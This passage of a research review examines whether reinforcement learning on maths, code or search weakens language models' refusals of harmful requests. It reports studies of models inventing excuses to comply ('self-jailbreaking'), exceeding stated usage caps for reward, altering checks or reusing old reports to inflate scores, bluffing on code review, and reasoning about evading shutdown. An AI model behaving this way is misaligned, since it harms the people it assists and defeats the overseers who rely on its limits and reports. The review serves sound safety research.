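*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence* found keyword counts uninformative for the Olmo base model, whose responses averaged 433 tokens, compared with 31 for the instruct model. A long response may contain an apology, a lecture and a set of instructions, so assessing it requires a human reader or a better automated judge.

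### Short runs and missing models

The zero RL models in these two studies have 7 billion parameters, and the SimpleRL-Zoo runs used only about 8,000 problems. R1-Zero is almost a hundred times larger and was trained for 10,400 steps. If training reduces refusals slowly, the drop could easily be too small to detect after a short run.

The effect of reinforcement learning can also change direction during training. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested Olmo 3 7B Think throughout its reinforcement learning on 76 scenarios about behaviour such as evading shutdown or deceiving overseers. The share of responses containing such reasoning was 38% just before reinforcement learning, rose to 46% around step 200 and ended at 12%. The model wasn't trained by zero RL, the scenarios don't measure refusals of harmful requests, and the two judges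 agreed only 55% of the time at the peak. Still, testing only at step 200 would have led to the opposite conclusion about the training from testing only the final model.

No comparable harm test appears to exist for the SimpleRL-Zoo models trained from Llama or Mistral, or for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, a zero RL model from Xiaomi. Testing the Llama model would be especially useful because it would show whether the Qwen results hold for a different model family. Its base, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 21% of harmful requests in the tests by Du and colleagues, so the test could also detect either a rise or a fall in refusals. Testing the Mistral-7B model would be less useful because its answers had turned into gibberish by the end of training.

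### Neutrality, compliance and amplification

The results fit the view that correctness rewards are neutral about compliance better than the view that they create a strong drive to comply, though the evidence is moderate. Qwen2.5-7B is the best test case because it refuses often enough before training for a drop to be noticeable. Yu and colleagues found that it refused 35% of BeaverTails requests, and the HarmBench judge marked 26.1% of its responses to such requests as harmful before training. If both figures apply to the same responses, about 40% of those that weren't refusals were harmful.

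If zero RL had removed every refusal, and the new answers were harmful as often as the old ones, the harmful-response rate would have risen by about 14 points. It rose by 2.1 points (95% interval about −1.8 to +6.0). On these assumptions, the model could have lost as many as two in five of its refusals, but not all of them. The calculation is rough because the two studies used different prompts, and the "step by step" opening may have left fewer refusals to lose.

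A weaker drive to comply remains possible. The overall harm rate rose slightly in all four pairs that didn't start from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the rise from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is too large to dismiss as chance. But a base model's refusals rely on partly different mechanisms from an instruct model's, so that result doesn't show that zero RL would have the same effect. The Olmo maths and code models show no sign of such a drive, although the change of template could have hidden a modest one.

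The two SimpleRL-Zoo models give weak support for amplification, which predicts that the same reward can push different base models in different directions. Their results did move in opposite directions, but Qwen2.5-7B's rise is within the range of chance, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's fall probably did not come from more refusals.

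## Reasoning training that starts from a model that already refuses

Instruct models often lose most of their refusals when developers train them to reason, even if the training covers only maths or code. Supervised fine-tuning on written-out solutions is a more likely cause than the outcome reward, and it can overwrite earlier safety training without any reward. In published tests, instruct models trained with reinforcement learning alone mostly kept refusing. If the outcome reward does cause the loss, zero RL may well weaken a base model's refusals too.

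### Harmful answers from nine reasoning models

In *Self-Jailbreaking* (ICLR 2026), Zheng-Xin Yong and Stephen Bach report some of the largest losses. They tested nine reasoning models on StrongREJECT, a public set of 313 plainly worded harmful requests. Each model had 500 tokens for its chain of thought. GPT-5 then scored the final answer from 1 to 5, and any score above 1 counted as harmful.

The reasoning models gave harmful answers to between 60% and 95% of the requests, while the ordinary models that Yong and Bach used for comparison did so for less than 5%. Yong and Bach call these comparison models "base models" but also describe them as safety-aligned, so most or all were probably instruct models.

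The trained models could still recognise harmful requests. For three of them, Yong and Bach added a question asking whether the request was safe or unsafe, and the models answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time. All three had learned at least partly from written solutions, so the result may not hold for models trained only by reinforcement learning. The test also contained only harmful requests, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

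### Self-jailbreaking

Yong and Bach use the term self-jailbreaking for cases in which a model's own chain of thought includes an excuse for helping. For example, when asked for a strategy to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, s1.1-7B first wrote that card theft is a serious crime. It then suggested that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, although the request didn't mention security testing, and went on to outline the theft. In other cases, the chains of thought treated the request as hypothetical, educational or for a story, or raised possible legal exceptions.

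These excuses explain only some of the harmful answers. GPT-5 detected them in the reasoning behind 20% to 60% of harmful answers, depending on the model. A model can also write an excuse and then refuse. After Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B with some safety examples, about 37% of its safe answers still followed a chain of thought that contained an excuse.

In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the chain of thought also contained an acknowledgment that the request was harmful or illegal. This figure is less informative than it looks, because GPT-5's instructions defined self-jailbreaking as making excuses despite clearly understanding the harm.

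Yong and Bach searched the 1,000 worked solutions used to train s1.1 and found none of the model's common excuses, such as "maybe the user", so the model did not copy them from that data. A model that has learned to consider several interpretations of a maths problem may do the same with a harmful request, and some of those interpretations will be innocent.

### What each model started from

Only two of the nine models, Nemotron and UniReason, went through reinforcement learning without supervised training in the same run. Neither started from an instruct model.

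| Model | Reasoning training | Starting model |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1 (7B, 14B and 32B) | Supervised | Qwen2.5-Instruct |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | Supervised | Qwen2.5-Math-7B base |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | Supervised | Llama 3.1, version not specified |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | Supervised, then reinforcement learning | Phi-4-mini |
| rStar-Coder-Qwen3-0.6B | Unknown | Qwen3, version not specified |
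| Nemotron 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B |
| UniReason 14B | Reinforcement learning | Qwen3-14B base |

Yong and Bach plot harmful-response rates for Nemotron and UniReason but don't give exact numbers. Both rates are within the overall range of 60% to 95%.

Nemotron's rate shows little about the effect of the reward, because the model may have lost its refusals before reinforcement learning began. Nvidia trained it from a model that had already learned to imitate R1's reasoning, and a larger model of the same kind was among those with high harmful-response rates. According to a footnote in the paper, Nemotron is compared with the ordinary Qwen model that preceded both stages of training, so the comparison measures the combined effect of imitation and reinforcement learning.

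It is also uncertain whether this chain started from an instruct model. Yong and Bach say it started from Qwen2.5-Instruct, but *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as the origin of the 7-billion-parameter R1-distilled Qwen. If the smaller version has a similar origin, Nemotron may never have had the safety training it supposedly lost.

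### UniReason is a zero RL model

Huan and colleagues created UniReason to compare reinforcement learning with supervised training. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on 47,000 maths problems, with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. The run lasted 140 steps, with 16 sampled answers per problem. UniReason is one of the few zero RL models with a published harmful-response rate.

That rate is at least 60%, but it isn't clear how much of it comes from the reasoning training. Yong and Bach list UniReason's starting model only as "Qwen3". The comparison model gives harmful answers less than 5% of the time, so it is much more likely to be the instruct version of Qwen3-14B than the base version. If so, the difference between the two rates includes the effect of safety training that UniReason never had.

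Huan and colleagues' other measurements suggest that the base model already gave many harmful answers. On IFEval, UniReason scored 70.0% and its base model 69.2%. The KL divergence between the two models was 0.019 on IFEval prompts, compared with 0.084 on maths problems. When asked to write a resignation email, UniReason produced only 14 tokens that the base model would have ranked differently. A model that changed so little on ordinary requests probably didn't go from refusing nearly all harmful requests to helping with most of them.

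This evidence is indirect because none of these prompts is harmful. A refusal can also depend on a few tokens at the start of a response, so refusals could change a lot even if the average change is small.

Huan and colleagues also trained two models from the same base by supervised learning on a larger Qwen model's solutions to the same problems. Both scored about 42% on IFEval, far below the base model. The one trained on shorter solutions without explicit thinking had a KL divergence of 0.283 on IFEval prompts, about 15 times UniReason's. The other model's resignation email had 158 tokens that the base model would have ranked differently. Supervised training thus changed behaviour on unrelated prompts much more than reinforcement learning did, as one would expect if it also overwrites refusals. Part of the difference may come from the learning rate, which was 50 times higher in the supervised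 runs.

### Lost refusals without a reward

The s1.1 models are the clearest evidence that reasoning training can remove refusals without any reward. They are Qwen2.5 instruct models fine-tuned on 1,000 worked solutions. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter version gave harmful answers to 80.2% of StrongREJECT requests.

Yong and Bach prevented this loss by adding just 50 examples of reasoning about harmful requests to the training set. The harmful-response rate fell to 4.9%, and the model's maths and science scores did not drop. This suggests that the original training set damaged refusals mainly because it taught a new style of response without showing how to refuse in that style. Zero RL also lacks refusal examples, but it trains the model on its own responses, so the model is less likely to lose the style in which it already refuses.

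Yong and Bach also looked for a tendency to comply in s1.1-7B's internal vectors. They gave its starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 100 questions from a test of excessive refusal, such as how to kill a Python process. They combined the questions with pairs of opposite instructions, such as always to help or always to decline. They used the average difference between the model's vectors under the opposing instructions as a "compliance direction", much as Arditi and colleagues had found a refusal direction. On StrongREJECT requests, s1.1-7B's vectors pointed much further towards compliance than its starting model's, even before the response began.

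Across 102 cases, s1.1-7B's self-jailbreaking sentences, in which it made excuses for complying, further raised its compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered a similar score for perceived harm by 2.9. For comparison, the researchers had the model write a different sentence in the same place, repeating this until the excuse was gone. These replacements changed both scores by 0.2 or less. Artificially raising the perceived-harm score after an excuse made the model refuse more often.

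These experiments show that s1.1-7B became more compliant and that its excuses contributed to the change. s1.1-7B learned only by imitation, so the experiments aren't evidence that rewarding correct answers has the same effect. Yong and Bach published no comparison of compliance scores between UniReason or Nemotron and the model each started from.

### Reinforcement learning for web search

In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Is Unsafe*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) used the same outcome-based training to teach base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B to use a search engine. They trained the models on about 400,000 factual questions instead of maths problems, and rewarded answers that exactly matched the reference answer. The models could also earn reward by placing their reasoning, searches and answer in the right tags. The training contained no harmful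 requests.

The researchers then sent each model 299 harmful requests. A judge model rated how firmly each response refused, and the researchers converted its ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. The figures below are average scores, not refusal rates. "Wikipedia" and "Google" are the two sources the models could search.

| Starting model | Before, Wikipedia test | After, Wikipedia test | Before, Google test | After, Google test |
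|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 91.8 | 92.5 | 95.8 | 91.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 96.2 | 97.1 | 98.8 | 97.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | Not reported | 38.5 | Not reported | 42.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B base | Not reported | 31.0 | Not reported | 35.6 |

The instruct models kept almost all their refusals. The largest change was a 4.7-point fall for Qwen in the Google test. This is evidence against a strong drive to comply, because the reward favoured answering every question and gave nothing to a refusal that lacked the required tags. The starting model also mattered, since with the same reward and data, the models that started as instruct models ended up 48 to 66 points higher than those that started as base models.

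Yang and colleagues give no scores for the two base models before training, so the models' low scores afterwards don't show that reinforcement learning weakened their refusals. After training, the Qwen base model could be very persistent. In one example, it used the harmful request as a search query, then searched for more specific versions until it had an answer. This could be because it had a drive to comply, or because it rarely refused before training and had since learned to search.

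The main scores understate how easily the trained instruct models' refusals can be bypassed. When Yang and colleagues forced Qwen to begin its response with a Wikipedia search, its refusal score fell from 92.5 to 76.7, and its score for answer safety fell from 89.5 to 73.1. Ten forced searches in a row reduced the scores to 61.7 and 50.9. They attribute this weakness to a reward that encourages useful searches regardless of whether they are harmful.

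A later version of their paper makes that explanation less convincing for refusals. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without search training scored 75.3 for refusal and 74.8 for answer safety when forced to begin with a search. These scores are close to the trained model's, so forcing the model to search first may account for most of the drop, although the two tests may have used different requests.

The training seems to have had more effect on the searches. When forced to search, Qwen wrote queries that scored 37.0 for safety without search training and 29.4 with it. According to the later version, queries became steadily more harmful over 200 training steps. Even without a forced search, the trained Qwen model once declined to help someone hack a bank's website and then searched for common hacking techniques. A test that scores only refusals would miss this change in the searches.

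### Why the results seem to conflict with those of Cho and colleagues

Cho and colleagues found that the harmful-response rates of instruct models rose by 4 percentage points or less after outcome-based reinforcement learning, while Yong and Bach's comparisons imply rises of at least 55 points. These findings are mostly compatible, because none of Yong and Bach's nine models is known to be an instruct model trained only by reinforcement learning. Both studies found large increases in harmful responses after supervised training.

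The tests also differ in almost every respect:

| | Cho and colleagues | *Self-Jailbreaking* |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1,418 from five sets | 313 from StrongREJECT |
| Prompt | The same short template for every model, with "Let's think step by step" | Settings recommended by each model's developer |
| Thinking | No separate section or fixed budget | 500 tokens |
| Judge | HarmBench classifier, plus a scoring model | GPT-5, on the final answer only |
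| Counts as harmful | A clear instance of the harmful behaviour | Any score above 1 out of 5 |

Both studies tested s1.1-32B and its starting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so their results give a rough idea of how much the measured increase in harmful responses depends on the test. Cho and colleagues measured harmful-response rates of 9.8% for the instruct model and 44.1% for s1.1-32B. Yong and Bach measured below 5% for the instruct model and 60% or more for s1.1-32B. The same training appears to raise the rate by about 34 percentage points in the first test and by more than 55 in the second.

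Yong and Bach's lower threshold for harm can't fully explain this difference. GPT-5 could give a score of 2 for a single non-trivial detail, while HarmBench requires an unambiguous example of the harmful behaviour. The lower threshold should raise both models' rates, but the instruct model's rate was lower in Yong and Bach's test.

The prompt better explains the opposite shifts. Cho and colleagues' "step by step" opening probably raised the instruct model's harmful-response rate. For s1.1-32B, the short template may have suppressed the model's usual long reasoning, and with it some of the excuses. Yong and Bach cite an earlier finding that reasoning models are much safer when prevented from thinking.

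The choice of requests could also have a large effect. In Cho and colleagues' test, s1.1-32B gave harmful responses to 20% of the hate speech requests but 50% of the BeaverTails requests. The effect of the 500-token thinking budget is harder to predict. A short budget might force the model to answer before its reasoning reaches a refusal, or it might leave less room for reasoning that justifies complying.

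These differences also make it hard to compare UniReason with the SimpleRL-Zoo version of Qwen2.5-7B, whose overall harmful-response rate was 28.6%. Both are zero RL models, but UniReason's much higher rate could come from a different test, its newer and larger base model, or its training.

### The comparison that would decide

Researchers could give the same harmful requests, in the same prompt, to the four existing models from Huan and colleagues' experiment (Qwen3-14B-Base, UniReason and the two supervised models) and count refusals, harmful answers and incoherent answers separately. If the base model refuses about as rarely as UniReason, the reward had little effect on refusals. If it refuses much more often, zero RL weakened them.

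A comparison with the supervised models would then show how much imitation adds. It would be fairer than Cho and colleagues' comparison, in which the supervised models improved much more at maths than the model trained by reinforcement learning. UniReason scored 87.8% on MATH500 and 55.7% on AIME 2024, and the supervised model that learned to think at length had similar scores of 85.0% and 52.0%.

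Researchers would also need to run both supervised training and reinforcement learning from an instruct model that refuses reliably, to separate the effect of the reward from the overwriting of safety training. If refusals disappeared only after supervised training, overwriting would be the better explanation. If they fell about as much after reinforcement learning, with similar gains in maths, the reward could be eroding them too. Running the final models through both studies' tests would show how much of the remaining gap comes from differences in prompts and judges.

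## Experiments that change what is rewarded

Other experiments isolate the reward's effect by keeping the training method and changing which responses are rewarded. They are the most direct tests of whether outcome rewards create a general drive to complete tasks. Models trained only on solvable maths problems almost stopped saying "I don't know", and rewarding that answer on a tenth of the problems brought it back in most of the models. Models also learned to break stated limits and to refuse harmful requests when those behaviours were rewarded.

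The reward clearly shapes the behaviour it covers. There is much less evidence that it also affects how the model responds to harmful requests, and comparisons between studies suggest that a model can lose most of its abstentions and still refuse such requests.

### Abstention on unanswerable problems

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained two base models and two instruct models on about 40,000 competition maths problems. They used PPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Every problem came with an instruction to write "I don't know" in the answer box if the model didn't know the answer.

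In other runs, unanswerable versions replaced some of the problems. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these versions by, for example, deleting a number needed for the solution. Only "I don't know" earned the reward on these problems.

The researchers then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions: 600 maths word problems, 246 altered competition problems, and 1,032 factual questions, one of which asks where all aliens are located. Before training, all four models abstained on between 0% and 20% of the questions on average. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of the word problems before ordinary training and on 8% afterwards. The table gives the abstention rates after training.

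| Starting model | Unanswerable share of training problems | Word problems | Competition problems | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 0% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 10% | 81% | 73% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B base | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B base | 10% | 4% | 1% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0% | 8% | 2% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10% | 85% | 90% | 99% |
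| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10% | 79% | 75% | 70% |

Adding the unanswerable problems lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by at most 2 percentage points on four of the five maths tests, and by 8 points on the fifth, which has only 40 problems. Some of the loss may come from flawed training data, since a manual check found that only 87% of the problems o3-mini altered met the researchers' criteria.

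The share of unanswerable problems also affected how often the models abstained. Abstention stayed low when the share was 1%. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on about 95% of the unanswerable questions, but its average maths accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B learned to abstain reliably only once the share reached 30%.

Other work confirms that models can learn to abstain when they are rewarded for it. *Abstain-R1* (2026) rewards a 3-billion-parameter model for abstaining and for explaining what information is missing. The model improved at both and still did well on answerable questions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the size of the reward for abstaining controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers.

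### How much of the drop comes from the reward

The fall in abstention was a fairly direct result of the training, although it looks like a drive to attempt everything. The prompt offered "I don't know" as an option, but in the ordinary runs that answer earned nothing, the same as a wrong answer, as in the earlier worked example. Most zero RL prompts don't offer the option, so models rarely abstain during training and there are fewer abstentions to discourage. The training by Shi and colleagues therefore probably discouraged abstention more than R1-Zero's did.

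Their measure also counts an abstention only if the answer box contains the exact words "I don't know", so a model that wrote "not enough information" would count as having attempted an answer. This could hide abstentions in a base model that follows formats poorly.

The 94% score on factual questions may overstate the model's ability to recognise unanswerable questions, because all the answerable questions in the tests were maths problems. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to anything outside maths would score 100% on the factual set. Adding answerable factual questions would show whether the model can tell them from unanswerable ones.

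Supervised training can reduce abstention too. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) counted the factual questions each model left without an identifiable answer. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct left 1,136. A model of the same size trained on R1's written solutions left 102, and one trained with reinforcement learning left 103. Imitation alone removed most of the abstentions, much as it removed s1.1's refusals of harmful requests.

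Tu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3 left 480 questions unanswered and R1 only 81. They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, but R1 was also trained on a large amount of supervised data. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin (2026) reports that current methods of improving reasoning make models hallucinate more when they use tools, which may be a related problem.

### When guessing and bluffing pay

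Outcome rewards don't always push a model towards attempting the task. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, show this by changing the penalty for wrong answers. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school maths problems. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one cost $\lambda$ points, and "I don't know" earned nothing. If the model is right with probability $p$ when it answers, answering pays more than abstaining when

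$$p - (1-p)\lambda > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

Before training, the model was right 70% of the time when it answered, so answering and declining to answer would give the same average reward if the penalty for a wrong answer were about 2.34. The researchers trained it with penalties above and below this value.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Accuracy at which answering breaks even | Abstentions after 100 steps |
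|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | 99% or more (two runs) |

The same algorithm and problems produced models that attempted almost everything or almost nothing, depending on the penalty for wrong answers. With the highest penalty, the model abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training, but with a penalty of 2.93 it kept answering because training raised its accuracy above the 75% needed for answering to be worthwhile.

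Zero RL has no penalty for wrong answers, so $\lambda$ is 0 and the reward favours attempting an answer over abstaining. A developer who wanted to keep abstentions could add a penalty and still use outcome rewards.

Bottman and Oblomkov also studied rewards that can teach a model to bluff. In one task, the model has to say whether a Python function is correct. If it says "buggy", it must supply an input on which the function fails, and it earns a reward of $r$ only if a program confirms the failure. If it says "correct", it always earns $b$, because passing tests can't prove that a function has no bugs. The model can therefore bluff by calling a buggy function correct.

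If the model's inputs expose the bug with probability $p$, the honest answer earns $pr$ on average. The simplest prediction is that the model stays honest when $pr/b$ is above 1, where $b$ is the reward for bluffing. For a 3-billion-parameter coding model, $p$ was 0.735 and $b$ was 0.3. With $r$ at 0.388, the honest answer earned 0.285 on average, slightly less than the bluff, and the share of buggy programs that the model called buggy fell from 66% to 0% within 20 steps. With $r$ at 0.817, the honest answer earned twice as much as the bluff, and the share was 74% after 100 steps.

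The prediction held up well when $pr/b$ was above 1. Across seven combinations of model and task, none of these runs ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time. But some runs with $pr/b$ slightly below 1 recovered, because the model got better at the honest task before it had stopped attempting it.

In the runs that collapsed, the reward trained the model to skip the difficult part of the task rather than persist with it. The model also kept the knowledge it had stopped using. On a similar logic task, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal vectors before reinforcement learning. The same classifier could still rank true and false cases well after ten runs had ended in bluffing. A zero RL model could therefore stop refusing harmful requests while still recognising them, as happened with the self-jailbreaking models.

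None of these runs was zero RL. The models were instruct models, most of which the researchers had fine-tuned further.

### How an answer spreads to other questions

A drive to comply would have to spread from maths to prompts that never appear in training. Bottman and Oblomkov found this kind of spread within their coding task. In one run, they trained the model only on buggy programs, so "buggy" was always the right answer, and rewarded the honest answer 1.25 times as much as the bluff. The model came to answer "buggy" for correct programs too. By step 30, it called none of them correct, compared with 80% before training.

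Zero RL has a similar imbalance, since it trains a model only on questions it should attempt. This makes it more plausible that the model learns the broad lesson "always attempt". But the coding model gave both answers often enough for the reward to favour one, whereas a base model seldom refuses a maths problem, so the reward has few refusals to discourage.

Their analysis of GRPO shows how much this matters. For a question with $n$ sampled responses, suppose the model attempts it with probability $h$ and otherwise refuses. In the version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the expected push towards attempting is

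$$(n-1)\,h(1-h)\,(R_{\text{attempt}} - R_{\text{refuse}})$$

where the two $R$ terms are the average rewards for attempting and refusing. If the model refuses half the time, $h(1-h)$ is 0.25. If it refuses once in a thousand responses, $h(1-h)$ is about 0.001, so the push is 250 times weaker for the same difference in reward. On this calculation, ordinary maths training should put little direct pressure on refusals. It doesn't rule out indirect effects, such as a shift in writing style.

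The push must also carry over to harmful requests. The researchers used the overlap between gradients to measure how far an update on one kind of program would change the model's answer on the other kind. Early in training, the effect carried over almost fully. However, both kinds of program belonged to the same task and had the same two possible answers, whereas a maths problem and a request for a weapon have much less in common.

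No one appears to have measured this overlap between maths problems and harmful requests in a base model. Measuring it would require only the starting model and a set of prompts, so it would take less compute than a full training run. If the overlap were close to zero, "always attempt" would be unlikely to transfer directly from maths problems to harmful requests, at least early in training.

### Breaking stated limits

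*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) tested whether rewarding completed work teaches a model to ignore limits on how it does that work. In the main example, the model uses tools to complete a set of computing jobs. It can run them locally or send requests to an external service, and the instructions cap the number of requests. The tools don't enforce the cap, so the model can earn a higher reward by exceeding it to complete more work. It can also reach the minimum goal within the cap.

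Shen trained one version with GRPO on the task reward alone. For another, Shen subtracted 1 from the reward for any violation during an attempt. The table gives results from 48 attempts by each model under a strict cap and 48 under a looser one.

| Measure | Before training | After task training | After safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met the goal within the strict cap | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
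| Exceeded the strict cap | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Work completed under the strict cap (maximum 1) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work completed under the looser cap (maximum 1) | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

All three models reached the minimum goal in every attempt under the strict cap. The task-trained model could have met the goal without breaking the cap, so it broke the cap to earn more. The results under the looser cap show that safety training preserved most of the improvement in legitimate work.

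The starting model was Qwen3.5-4B. Shen labels it "Base", meaning the model before this training, which could be either a pretrained model or an instruct model. It was probably an instruct model, because the Qwen team usually puts "Base" in the names of its pretrained models, as in Qwen3-14B-Base, and the starting model was already good at multi-step work with tools. The results are therefore evidence about outcome rewards in general, but probably not about zero RL.

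The violations also spread to tasks outside the training set. Shen tested the models on four versions of a task in which they had to publish work using up-to-date evidence and approvals. Across the four, the share of attempts that met all the requirements fell from 55% before training to 39% after task training. It fell in three versions and rose slightly in the fourth. Training with the penalty raised the overall share to 75%.

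A model can learn to exceed limits routinely even when most of its training tasks don't reward it. After 128 updates in which only a quarter of the tasks rewarded exceeding a limit, the model made profitable violations in 97.9% of its attempts at the capped computing task.

This is good evidence that a task reward can make a model less likely to follow explicit rules, but here breaking the rules increased the reward. In maths problems, a correct answer already gets full credit, so a model can't get more by breaking a rule. In Shen's mixtures, breaking a rule increased the reward in 25%, about 50% or 100% of the training tasks. A mixture with no such tasks would be closer to maths training.

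Coding rewards can be riskier. In another of Shen's tasks, the model had to repair software and publish a valid test report, but it could change the checks or reuse an old report. Violations rose from 1 of 48 attempts to all 48, and the reported scores went up while the actual repairs got worse. In R1-Zero's training, the model only wrote an answer for a compiler to test, so it had fewer such opportunities.

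These results also fit poorly with a drive to comply. The cap was part of the instructions, so such a drive should have made the model respect it more after training. Instead, the task-trained model became less obedient and better at earning reward. Helping with a harmful request means doing what the user asks, so a model could become worse at respecting limits without becoming more likely to help with harm.

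### Rewarding refusals

The most direct way to change refusals is to reward them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAlign*, trained models on roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, about 3,000 of each, plus a smaller set designed to detect excessive refusal. Their safety reward is

$$R_s = \begin{cases} r_f V_f + r_a V_r & \text{for a harmful prompt}\\ r_f V_f - r_a V_r & \text{for a harmless prompt}\end{cases}$$

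$V_f$ is 1 if the response has the required format, and $V_r$ is 1 if the final answer contains a stock refusal phrase. Both are otherwise 0. The constants $r_f$ and $r_a$ set the size of each part of the reward. A refusal therefore raises the reward on a harmful prompt and lowers it on a harmless one. In the full method, a separate reward model also adds reward for above-average answers to harmless prompts.

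The method worked well on instruct models. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the attack success rate on StrongREJECT's plain harmful requests fell from 3.5% to 0.3%. On jailbreaks that another model had written and refined, it fell from 67.7% to 4.6%. The model's score on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones improved slightly, from 88.9% to 91.3%. The larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 96.3% to 93.1% on those requests, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct lost 8.3 points on school maths problems.

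In one run, Zhang and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B with only the safety reward to produce AlphaAlign-Zero. They report that it became safer than Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had gone through the usual instruction and safety training. AlphaAlign-Zero recognised harmful requests early in training, and it refused fewer and fewer harmless requests as training continued.

The prompt told the model to evaluate the safety of the question first and to answer "Sorry, I can't comply" if it was unsafe. The base model therefore didn't have to discover refusal for itself, and the prompt alone may have produced some of the improvement. The researchers' tests also used the refusal phrases to help decide whether an attack had failed, so the reward and the tests partly measured the same thing.

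The opposite reward has the opposite effect: rewarding a model for complying with harmful requests removes its refusals.

AlphaAlign-Zero shows that reinforcement learning from a base model can increase refusals when refusals are rewarded. It also suggests that a base model can already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones well enough to learn from a simple reward. A zero RL model that rarely refuses may therefore still be able to recognise harm. But the experiment doesn't show what happens when the reward is unrelated to harmful requests, as in maths training.

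Researchers could test that by giving AlphaAlign-Zero a second stage of training, only on maths, and tracking its refusals as its accuracy rises. The model refuses often enough that a drop would be easy to see, and it has no supervised safety training for the maths stage to overwrite. However, its refusals would be newly trained, and might be more or less fragile than those a base model learns from ordinary text.

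### Is abstention like refusing harm?

A model can use similar words to abstain and to refuse a harmful request, but it should abstain when it can't give a reliable answer and refuse harm even when it knows the answer. A reward could therefore discourage "I don't know" without affecting "I won't help with that".

Results for the same starting models suggest that training can make a model abstain less on unanswerable questions without making it much more likely to respond harmfully. After the maths training by Shi and colleagues, the Qwen2.5-7B base model abstained on only 1% of unanswerable questions, but Cho and colleagues found little change in harmful responses after SimpleRL-Zoo's maths training of the same base model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost about three quarters of its abstentions on word problems. Its harmful responses rose only slightly after Cho and colleagues' maths training, and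 it kept almost all its refusals after Yang and colleagues' search training.

The comparison is rough because the training runs differ. SimpleRL-Zoo used far fewer problems, and its prompts did not offer "I don't know" as an answer. Still, if the two behaviours relied on the same mechanism, refusals of harmful requests would probably have fallen much further.

The link may be closer in base models such as Pythia, because they often refused harmful requests with a claim of inability, which is very close to an abstention.

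The models from the abstention study are well suited to testing whether abstention and refusal are linked. Researchers could send the same harmful and harmless requests to the Qwen2.5-7B base model, the version trained only on solvable problems, and the version trained with 10% unanswerable ones. The two trained versions differ only in whether abstaining earned credit on some problems. If the version trained only on solvable problems refused harmful requests less often than both of the others, that would be good evidence of a link.

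The judges would have to count "I don't know" separately from other refusals, because the version trained to abstain might give that answer to a question about explosives, and most harm classifiers would mark it as safe. If it also said "I don't know" to a question about baking bread, it would just be abstaining on anything that didn't look like maths.

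## How zero RL changes the first words of a response, and what that does to refusals

In some models, zero RL mainly changes the first word or two of a response. The first words of a base model's response can strongly affect whether it refuses a harmful request. Zero RL could therefore make refusals more or less common, depending on which opening it makes more likely and what usually followed that opening in the pretraining data. This is a concrete mechanism for the amplification hypothesis, but nobody has shown that it changes the refusals of a zero RL model.

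### Openings that improve reasoning

Most of the evidence comes from *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, by Sophie Wang, Amil Dravid and colleagues. They noticed a pattern in the Olmo 3 7B base model's answers to the MATH-500 problems. Half of its correct answers began with a full stop and a blank line, compared with 14% of its wrong ones. (The full stop completes the prompt's last sentence, which lacks one.)

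To test whether the opening causes the better answers, the researchers supplied the first tokens themselves and let the model write the rest. This leaves the weights unchanged. The probability of a whole response to a prompt $x$ splits into two parts:

$$p(c, y \mid x) = p(c \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, c)$$

Here $c$ is the opening and $y$ is everything after it. Supplying the opening shows how the model continues from it, regardless of how often the model would choose that opening itself. Reinforcement learning can change either how often the model chooses an opening or how it continues from one.

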